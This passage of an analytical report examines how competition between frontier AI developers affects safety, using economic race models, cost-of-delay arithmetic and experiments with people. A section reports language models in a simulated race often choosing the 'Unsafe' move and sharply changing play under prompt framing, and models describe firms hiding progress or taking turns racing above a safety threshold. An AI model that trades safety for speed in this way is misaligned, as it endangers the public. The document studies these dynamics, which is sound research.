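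If the leader adopts the technology, it still charges $10, and its margin rises from $1 to $2 on each of 90 units, a gain of $90. If the follower adopts it instead, the price falls to the old leader's cost of $9, and the follower earns $1 on each of 100 units, or $100. If the technology costs $95, only the follower would buy it. The follower then becomes the leader, and the same reasoning applies to the next technology. If both firms adopted at once, the price would fall to $8 and neither would recover the $95.

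This alternation can continue forever if adoption is cheap enough and a 1 percent price cut raises sales by at least 1 percent. If customers respond less to price, profits from each new technology shrink until no firm adopts one, and the last firm to adopt keeps the lead. Taking turns also lets the firms avoid the harshest price competition. Frequent lead changes in Giovannetti's model are therefore a sign of fairly mild rivalry, in which a company that has just taken the lead can rest for a period.

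OpenAI's quick return to first place in late 2025 suggests that frontier developers don't rest in this way. Theory alone could not have predicted which pattern AI would follow. *The dynamics of Bertrand price competition with cost-reducing investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2018) models the same basic contest with technology that improves partly by chance. The model has a huge number of possible outcomes, most of which involve leapfrogging when the firms take turns to move.

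### What it costs to wait

The value of a lead affects safety mainly through how much a company loses by delaying a release. Each day of delay costs the same however long the lead would last, but it uses up a larger share of a short lead. Suppose a company has a model ready to release, and each day in first place earns it $3 million more than a day in second. A 14-day delay then costs $42 million, out of the extra $147 million it would earn from a 49-day lead or $1,056 million from a 352-day lead.

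If a company's managers want to maximise profit, they should compare the $42 million with what the tests are worth. The length of the lead makes no difference to that comparison, although losing such a large part of a short lead may well alarm them. A short lead also limits the total loss, because by day 49 the company has lost all it can from this lead, however much longer it tests.

Uncertainty about when the rival will overtake makes delay slightly cheaper when leads are short. If the rival could overtake on any day, with an average wait of 49 days, it may do so during the 14 days of testing. An earlier release would then have earned nothing extra on the remaining test days. The expected cost of the delay is $37 million, compared with $41 million if the average wait is 352 days.

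A delay costs even less if the company already holds first place. Suppose its older model brings in $2.5 million of the $3 million a day. Holding back the replacement costs only $0.5 million a day, or $7 million for two weeks. This is the replacement effect again, and one reason to count changes of the leading model separately from changes of the leading company. A developer that follows its own best model with a slightly better one loses little by testing for longer, unless a competitor is about to overtake both models.

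Each day of delay can lose the leader more customers when leads are short, if customers who switch to the leader then stay. For example, if 1,000 business customers use other companies' models and 2 percent of those remaining switch permanently to the leader each day, the leader gains 628 customers in 49 days. After a 14-day delay, it has only 35 days left and gains 507, a permanent loss of 121 customers. With a 352-day lead, the company would win nearly all of them either way, so the same delay would lose it less than one customer, although the others would arrive two weeks later.

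Early customers may be worth more to a firm than the money they pay. *Co-Evolution of Firms and Consumers and the Implications for Market Dominance* models firms that keep adopting profitable ideas while customers look for the best match, and finds that the combination can leave one firm dominant in the long run. This effect is weaker in AI to the extent that business customers avoid long commitments and switch back when the ranking changes.

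Rivals' reactions can matter even more than customers'. Suppose a competitor with a nearly finished model learns that the company is still testing and rushes out its release by day 14. The company then loses its entire 49-day lead, and its two weeks of testing cost $147 million instead of $42 million. A competitor that is 352 days behind has nothing ready to rush out. But if a competitor always releases 49 days after the company does, testing only postpones the lead, which costs about $0.6 million at a 10 percent discount rate. A safety team would therefore want to know whether the rival's release date is fixed, depends on the company's launch, or can move earlier during testing.

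A company that releases more models in a year also spends more on testing, even if each test costs the same. At $3 million a day, 14 days of testing for one release costs $42 million. Seven such releases take 98 days, more than a quarter of the year, and cost $294 million. Staff and computing costs add up in the same way. A company could save money by combining several updates into one release, or by testing small updates less thoroughly, which is reasonable if they add little risk.

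However, the lead can change more often without each company releasing more often. If it changes twice as often because twice as many companies are competing, each can keep its old release schedule and pay for the same number of tests.

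## Models in which speed raises the risk of disaster

In the models so far, a company that rushed risked only money and customers. Other models add the danger that a hastily built AI system causes a disaster, which would ruin the company's rivals as well. They help explain when a company would give up some of its lead for safety.

### Safety in a single race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues later described. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

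Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins with a safety level of

s = Δ / e,

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. (If Δ is larger than e, the leader takes no risk at all.) Suppose the lead is 0.1, the enmity is 0.5, and the leader starts with a safety level of 0.6. A follower that accepts defeat gets half of 0.6, or 0.3. It could instead win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.5, which would be worth almost 0.5. The leader then has to lower its safety to stay in front, and this tempts the follower to go lower still. They stop when the leader reaches 0.2. Defeat is then worth 0.1 to the follower,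 and it could win only with a safety level below 0.1, which would be worth less.

| Leader's gap in capability | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |

A close race is riskier because a follower that is only slightly behind can win by giving up a little safety. Lower enmity reduces the risk because a team that loses less by coming second gives up less safety to win. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use this result to argue that AI companies should promise to donate much of any enormous profit. If the companies valued the donations as highly as their own success, promising to give away half would have the same effect as halving the enmity between them.

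Extra teams make a close race more likely. Suppose the enmity is 1 and capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Going from two teams to five cuts the top team's average lead from 0.67 to 0.33 and raises the chance of disaster from 42 percent to 67 percent.

Knowing more about capabilities also makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, the chance of disaster is 42 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even that. A team that knows it is just behind can be sure that a small cut in safety would put it in front, whereas the same cut by a team that knows neither capability would certainly add risk and have only a small chance of changing the result.

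Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the race, so the less capable side sometimes wins. Rivals that discover they are close in capability still cut safety drastically, but rivals that discover they are far apart compete less. Therefore, if a small advantage nearly settles the race, publishing everyone's capability is more dangerous than letting each side know only its own. Otherwise, it is less dangerous. Luck also plays a part in frontier AI, so Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information may not apply there.

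Whether a small gap is more dangerous than a wide one depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that trails a moderately hostile rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a broader finding by Stafford and co-authors that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A rival that is far behind and dreads losing has a reason to take risks.

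*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the effect of the number of competitors, not the gap between them. Firms in the model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and each divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed. When the market is large enough, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. More competitors could therefore bring both more frequent lead changes and less safety work, even if each company keeps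 its old release schedule.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In a single race, nobody can slow down now and benefit from a rival's restraint later. Fudenberg and Koh make this possible in a model where two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can handle without danger. As they improve, it rises at a fixed speed g, strictly between 0 and 1.

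There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard can grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. A pause does not remove the hazard immediately, because the existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

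Until a disaster ends both firms' profits, each firm earns

e^(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. Development costs nothing in this model, so the danger is the only reason to slow down. Two firms that are level at the threshold can avoid it by advancing at speed g. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing: the firms hold the growth of their capabilities to the speed at which safety can keep up.

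Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. The model's unit of time is arbitrary, so let it be 50 months. Profits then grow at these monthly rates, as long as there is no disaster:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 1% | 0% |
| Firm races | 3% | 2% |

Racing adds 2 percentage points to a firm's growth whatever its rival does. But if both race, each grows only 1 point faster than if both pace, because each firm's progress reduces the other's profit. These two differences give the cutoffs between three regimes, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which equal 0.5 and 1 in the model's units.

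| Hazard from racing | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 1% a month | Racing |
| From 1% to 2% a month | Racing or pacing |
| Above 2% a month | Pacing |

If the hazard is below 1 percent a month, both firms do better when both race than when both pace. Either firm can secure at least the payoff from mutual racing by racing, whatever the other does, so permanent pacing breaks down. From 1 to 2 percent, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone if its rival intends to keep racing. Above 2 percent, a firm that is ahead would slow down even if its rival never did, because it would lose 2 points of growth a month but avoid a larger hazard for as long as it stayed ahead.

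These firms would accept a hazard of just under 1 percent a month, or about an 11 percent chance of disaster in a year, for profits that are 13 percent higher at the end of the year. They ignore any harm beyond their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would find pacing easier.

The table's cutoffs apply directly when the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. If the hazard grows with distance, they apply to the effective hazard, the constant rate at which racing would be worth the same. More patient firms then have more reason to pace, because the worst danger comes late in the race. Faster progress on safety also strengthens the case for pacing, since the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If g rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the cutoffs halve to 0.5 and 1 percent a month.

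### Letting the follower catch up

When one firm is ahead, the follower races because it can speed up without adding to the danger, which depends only on the more advanced firm. The leader's speed therefore determines the danger to both firms. The leader can keep racing to preserve its lead, or slow down until the follower catches up and then match its pace.

Suppose the hazard is 1.8 percent a month and the firms discount future profits by 6 percent a month. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold, and the follower would need five months of racing to reach the leader's present position. For the leader, racing forever is worth 17.2 months of its current profit. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the follower catches up after ten months. Slowing down is worth 18.5 months of profit if the follower then paces too, but only 17.0 months if both firms then race. The leader's choice therefore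 depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

Whether the leader waits also depends on the size of the gap. Its profits stop growing while it waits, so it won't wait indefinitely. In this example, it waits for a follower that is up to 15 months of racing behind. If its lead is longer, it races forever to keep it. A small gap therefore favours safety here, whereas it was the main source of danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

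### Taking turns

When the hazard is in the middle range and the firms are patient enough, they can both earn more by cooperating through turn-taking than through pacing. One firm races while the other pauses, then they swap roles. If either departs from the schedule, both race forever, which gives each a reason to keep to it.

Taking turns at racing can be profitable because a firm that is far ahead earns a great deal. Pacing for 50 months would multiply each firm's profit by 1.65. If one firm races for 50 months while the other pauses, the racer's profit grows to 7.4 times its starting level and the other's shrinks to 0.4 times, for an average of 3.9. At a hazard of 1.2 percent a month, the firms have only a 55 percent chance of avoiding a disaster for that long. Allowing for that risk, their average expected profit at that point is 2.1 times the starting level, still more than pacing would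 yield.

Short turns don't work as well. After ten months, pacing is the better choice by the same calculation, because the lead is still too small to make up for the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's schedule, each turn lasts longer than the one before. The firms also have to be more patient than in the previous example, with a discount rate and hazard totalling less than 4 percent a month.

Taking turns is also dangerous. With g = 1/2 and one firm always racing, the firm in front is above the safety threshold throughout the schedule, except briefly when the two are level. A lead that changes hands regularly could therefore be a sign that companies are cooperating to raise their profits rather than to make AI safer.

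### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. With a deployment lag of L, a firm that secretly stops pacing can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. If the lag is six months and g = 1/2, that lead equals three months of racing. The rival can then race too, but no faster, so it never closes the gap.

The table assumes a constant hazard and uses the same α, β, g and discount rate. It gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive and the largest gap that a leader would let a follower close when there is no lag.

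| Hazard from racing, per month | Largest gap, in months of racing | Longest deployment lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 2 months | 4 months |
| 1.4% | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.8% | 15 months | 30 months |

If the hazard is below 1 percent a month, pacing fails however short the lag, while above 2 percent it can last however long the lag. Between those levels, a few months of secrecy can determine whether the firms race or pace, especially when the hazard is barely high enough to make them want to pace.

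Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes that greater danger makes competitors more careful. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to succeed takes almost everything. If the first player's system causes a disaster, the second suffers equally, so waiting offers no protection. Because the harm is the same whether a player goes first or second, it cancels out when the player compares the two options, and a worse disaster deters neither player.

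Fudenberg and Koh's model and Tan's model differ on whether a company can make itself safer by slowing down. The leader can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because it determines the risk of disaster, but not in Tan's, where the other player will deploy anyway. Tan's assumptions fit frontier AI poorly unless developers come to believe that the next lead change would be the last.

### The contest and the hazard externality

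Gan tries to separate the reasons that companies race. The model covers a period of very fast progress, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to research into more capable models. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A company with a one-year head start over two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, rather than a third of the time.

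The hazard rises with model capability and the speed of progress, and falls with safety knowledge. A year of safety research, using an assumed 5 percent of computing power, cuts the hazard by 64 percent at every later level of capability. A slower company has more safety knowledge when it reaches the dangerous levels, but it also spends longer at each one.

When the companies race, they put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for all three companies, chosen to maximise their combined expected value. Under this rule, the share falls to 0.06 percent, the time to finish rises to 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 6 percent. The companies still finish because their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay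 them by no more than a year, it could reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent.

Two forces make the companies go faster than they would under the common rule. They are competing for the prize, and each counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe at one company would destroy the future profits of all three. Gan calls this second force the hazard externality.

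Each force changes how much safety a company demands in return for waiting another month. Discounting reduces the expected payoff by 0.25 percent for each month of delay, so under the common rule the companies wait if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by at least 0.0025. A company that counts only a third of the benefit needs three times that reduction, 0.0075. The contest raises the monthly loss to 2.75 percent, because waiting also worsens the company's odds of winning. A racing company, which still counts only a third of the benefit, therefore demands a reduction of 0.083.

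| Forces at work | Required hazard reduction per month of delay | Research share | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and the contest then accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. When each company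 ignores its rivals' losses, the prize has three times as much influence on its decisions.

The split also depends on how dangerous the scenario is. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first, 20 percent when Gan removes it second, and 44 percent on average.

In Gan's model, when companies immediately publish all capability findings, they work from one shared frontier. This ends the contest between them, because a discovery by one company leaves their odds of winning unchanged. It also removes the hazard externality, because a company that speeds up the shared frontier raises the whole industry's hazard in the same proportion. Each company therefore gives the benefits and dangers of speed the same weight as they have in the common rule, and the average research share falls to 0.06 percent.

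Publication would have a weaker effect in practice. A company that publishes late has a head start until it does, which restores some of the competition. Companies could also keep their best research private, and foreign competitors could use whatever they publish.

One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals may even speed up in response to a small cut if the prize is small compared with what each company keeps whether or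 not it wins.

All of Gan's numbers describe a scenario and, Gan writes, "are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk". The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the period lasted less than about 13 months, or if racing carried less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, the model could not produce the assumed 50 percent research share at any strength of contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, although those answers did not assume progress as rapid as the scenario's.

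### What the models imply about overtaking

None of these researchers varied how often the lead changes. Armstrong and colleagues' race has a single winner. Gan's companies all choose the same speed and finish together. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing outcome, the follower catches up but does not overtake, and the firms exchange the lead only when they take turns. Any conclusion about frequent lead changes therefore has to come from the conditions that usually accompany them: small gaps, short leads and progress that rivals cannot see.

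The two 2026 models with a moving hazard are also of little use for studying safety spending, because the companies in them can reduce the danger only by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, and Gan keeps safety research at 5 percent of computing power. Gan does test larger safety shares, but by imposing them on every company. When the share is 25 percent, the companies raise their capability research to 75 percent, which is all the computing power they have left. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, whereas it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. Companies that increase their safety budgets could therefore lose part of the benefit by racing harder.

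Small gaps lead companies to take more risk if they are competing for one final prize and each would hate to lose it. In a continuing contest, a leader gives up less by waiting for a close rival to catch up, so a small gap can make restraint easier. But this works only if the leader expects the rival to slow down after catching up, and a company that competitors have repeatedly overtaken has little reason to expect that.

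Frequent lead changes cannot prove that companies would refuse to pace themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms below the safety threshold race even when they intend to pace themselves later, because racing is still harmless. Repeated overtaking could mean that developers are ignoring the danger, or that they don't think they have reached it yet.

Short leads reduce the danger if they make it less important to come first. In Gan's model, a head start matters less when, for example, customers can switch to an AI model released later. If a head start mattered half as much, the companies would cut their research share from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, they would put everything except the safety share into research, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81 percent.

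This is better support for the optimistic hypothesis than the patent-race models offer, but it depends on the value of being first, not on the number of lead changes. Leads can also shorten because leading has become more profitable, so more frequent lead changes don't necessarily mean that being first is worth less. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety is Δ / e, the gap between teams divided by what a team loses by coming second. If closer competition halves both, safety stays the same. It improves only if the loss shrinks by a larger proportion than the gap.

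The models differ most on the effects of hiding progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they can see how close their rivals are, because they compete only once and cannot respond later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's move, so seeing it early helps to deter it. Frontier developers compete again with every release, which makes the second model more relevant to them, at least until they think the contest is about to end. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by permanently embedding an outside evaluator such as the research organisation METR.

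## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

Experiments show how people behave in a race when they have real money at stake and a rival just ahead or behind, whereas mathematical models show what competitors would do if they calculated perfectly. Most of these experiments measure how hard people compete, but a recent one also makes them choose between speed and safety.

### A choice between Safe and Unsafe

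In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved their company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who went further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Players also earned up to 2.4 points a round, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe.

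Playing Unsafe was risky only for players who won or tied. A winner's chance of losing everything they had earned in the race was their share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe a third of the time had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. Players who finished behind faced no such risk but kept only their points from individual rounds.

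The table gives average earnings in points for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, players who cannot vary their moves do best by matching their rival, so each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. A player who can vary their moves can beat a rival who always plays Safe by half a step with a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries a 10 percent risk and raises average earnings from 59 points to 99.

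Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses: that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels, and their choice among six gambles before the race did not predict how they played. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

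The researchers then did an exploratory search for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Such findings are less reliable, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance. The strongest predictor was the rival's last move. In the fullest version of the analysis, its coefficient was 0.607, so a player whose own last move was Safe had 1.8 times the odds of playing Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

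The type of regression that Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a smaller coefficient of 0.282, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, although those differences could have developed from the players' first exchanges.

### Does falling behind make people less careful?

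Position in the race had a less consistent effect. The table shows how each extra step of lead changes a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the fullest analysis.

| Moves in the last round | Coefficient per step ahead | Change in odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

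Being ahead was significantly associated with more caution only after both players had chosen Safe, and even that result was barely significant (p = 0.048). The estimated effect shrank to −0.238 and was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first move. There is stronger evidence that the pattern reverses after a player's own Unsafe move (p = 0.011). Both players can have chosen Safe in at most 42 percent of rounds, since 58 percent of all choices were Unsafe. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the evidence for this was also weak.

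Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour. Everyone moves at least one step per round, so a player can only lead, or win outright, by having played Unsafe more often than their opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that winners played Unsafe more often than losers by an average of 16 percentage points. A follower who switches to Unsafe may be afraid of losing, or may simply vary their play.

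The paper's title is therefore an overstatement. People seem to respond to a rival's recklessness, but there is little evidence that being behind matters much by itself. If AI companies behaved the same way, a competitor that visibly cut corners would threaten safety more than one that merely took the lead.

Research on tournaments gives clearer reasons to expect followers to gamble. Suppose a competitor is 5 points behind with one round left. A cautious option adds 10 points for certain, and a bold one adds 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both add 10 points on average, but if the leader is cautious, the follower can win only by choosing the bold option, which succeeds half the time.

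Domingos and Han cite experiments, including work by Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka (2010), in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward. Their evidence that relative standing matters also includes a study by Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) of how competitors' rank partway through a tournament relates to risk-taking. The effect varies with the contest's rules and people's earlier wins and losses.

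Taking risks in a tournament is different from playing Unsafe. A bold tournament competitor accepts a wider spread of results, which helps someone who is behind and can hurt someone who is ahead. Playing Unsafe gives the leader and the follower the same extra half-step, and the danger comes later. Skipping safety tests resembles playing Unsafe because it is certain to save time, whereas betting the next model on an unproven research idea resembles a tournament gamble. Evidence that followers gamble in tournaments is therefore more relevant to which research trailing companies choose than to their safety testing.

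### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, also had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. The table compares six of these models with people. To measure what each group responded to, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict Unsafe moves from five facts about the race. The last two columns show how much its predictions relied on two of those facts.

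| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight of rival's last move | Weight of gap between players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost as often as people did, but the rival's last move hardly predicted its choices. Claude Opus 5's 43 percent is misleading because both copies nearly always played Unsafe at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, so the rival's last move only indicated which risk level applied. Gemini 3 Flash also reacted to risk far more than people did, playing Unsafe 100 percent of the time at the lowest level and 54 percent at the highest.

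People played in more varied ways than any one model. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among people, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

The models were also very sensitive to instructions. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker instead of a very cautious person, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

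Only the two small OpenAI models played in races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time in races of those sizes, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these figures do not isolate the effect of more competition. When the prompt did not describe the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described a keen risk-taker, the order reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the rule that Unsafe moves put a player in front, which also makes position hard to interpret in the experiments with people.

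The models may also have failed to keep track of the race. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the comparison did not take this test. Their results are weak evidence of how company leaders would behave, because a single line in the prompt could drastically change the models' choices.

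### Effort in laboratory patent races

Other experiments leave safety out and measure how hard people compete. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Sinda Kassab and Huan Xie (2025) had 94 people play 470 races based partly on Fudenberg and colleagues' model with single and double steps. Players could move zero, one or two steps per round, and both gained an extra step if both invested. In the longer races, players averaged 1.65 steps of their own when level, 1.47 when leading and 0.84 when behind. In theory, a follower two or more steps behind should stop at once, so followers persisted more than predicted. Players who started ahead still won about 95 percent of the time.

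Daniel Zizzo had found similar persistence in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, his test of Harris and Vickers' model. Players who were level invested more near the end of the race, as the model predicted, but trailing players kept competing even when the gap widened.

*Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) tested races with many prizes and no fixed end, which are a closer match for frontier AI. In theory, small changes in the rules should determine whether rivals keep competing or one settles into a permanent lead. People reacted to the rules much less than the theory predicts, and in most versions one player became an entrenched leader. Investment was highest when the players were close. Frequent overtaking is therefore not typical when people play an endless race, and its persistence in AI needs another explanation, such as large differences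 in luck or easy imitation.

The clearest causal evidence comes from *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014). Players bought a chance of moving one step ahead. A 20 percent chance cost 24 points, and a 40 percent chance cost 96. A leader earned 200 points per round and a follower earned nothing. Players who were level earned 100 each in the mild version of the game and nothing in the fierce version, which represented a price war. The computer randomly chose who started level and who started behind, so past behaviour could not explain the difference between them.

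| Starting position | Chance of ending after each round | Change in investment under fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 10% | +35% |
| Level | 80% | +28% |
| Behind | 10% | −20% |
| Behind | 80% | −42% |

The results match the 2005 theory of Aghion and colleagues, in which fierce competition encourages innovation by firms that are level and discourages it by followers. Followers cut back less when the game was likely to continue, because catching up then also gave them a chance to lead later. Players could spend only on progress, so the experiment does not show what companies would do about safety.

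### From players to companies

The tendency to compete hardest when rivals are close is the finding most likely to carry over to companies, because it appeared under several different sets of rules. The safety findings are less likely to carry over, because players saw immediately whether their rival had chosen the option labeled "Unsafe". AI companies see each other's release dates but seldom know how much testing or computing power went into safety, so they have to guess at their rivals' safety choices, which mattered most in the experiment.

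Players could also stay out of danger by falling behind. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and a rival always plays Unsafe. A player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 points over nine rounds. Playing Unsafe from the start and tying would earn only 6.8 on average, because tied players risk losing everything. A company that falls behind gets no such protection if a competitor's model causes a catastrophe. Models with a shared hazard give different results on whether this would make followers more careful, so the experiment's findings cannot be applied directly to AI companies.

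Each player decided alone, within two minutes, and could earn at most a £5 bonus from the whole session. A release decision at an AI company may involve managers, safety staff, lawyers and a board. They could restrain a reckless executive, but they also answer to investors who may want an earlier launch. Customers could also encourage caution by leaving after an accident, or speed by switching to a rival's better model.

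Players earn nothing from a lead until the game ends, as in a patent race, so the experiment cannot test the optimistic hypothesis that short leads ease the pressure.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied how often the lead could change. The closest design is from Aghion and colleagues, who gave every follower a free 30 percent chance of catching up in each round, on top of any chance it bought. They kept the free chance fixed, but suggested that later experiments could study the effects of patent protection and research subsidies, both of which it can represent. Raising it would shorten leads. An experiment on safety would also need to let followers overtake the leader instead of only drawing level, and give players a reason to delay.

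One possible design would have a computer give new, better models to two players in turn. Whoever received one would decide how many rounds to test it before releasing it and taking the lead. Each round of testing would lower the chance of a disaster, but the player would earn nothing extra in the meantime, and the rival might receive an even better model. If players released at once, leads would have these average lengths and values:

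| Chance of a new model per round | Extra income per round of leading | Average lead | Average value of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 points | 10 rounds | 2,000 points |
| 40% | 200 points | 2.5 rounds | 500 points |
| 40% | 800 points | 2.5 rounds | 2,000 points |

With an income of 200 points per round, if players test each model less when new ones arrive more often, the result would support the pessimistic hypothesis. If they test more, it would support the optimistic one. Raising the income to 800 points while keeping the arrival rate the same would show how much the results depend on profit rather than the pace of overtaking. Players would fall behind mainly because of the computer's timing, so their position would depend little on how reckless they had been.

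A disaster should end both players' earnings in some pairs and only the responsible player's in others, to show whether shared danger makes people more careful. Players in some pairs should also see how long their rival tested each model, while players in other pairs see only the release. If testing times converged only when players could see them, publishing testing times could help or harm safety, depending on whether players moved toward the longer time or the shorter one.

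## What races in other industries did to effort and quality

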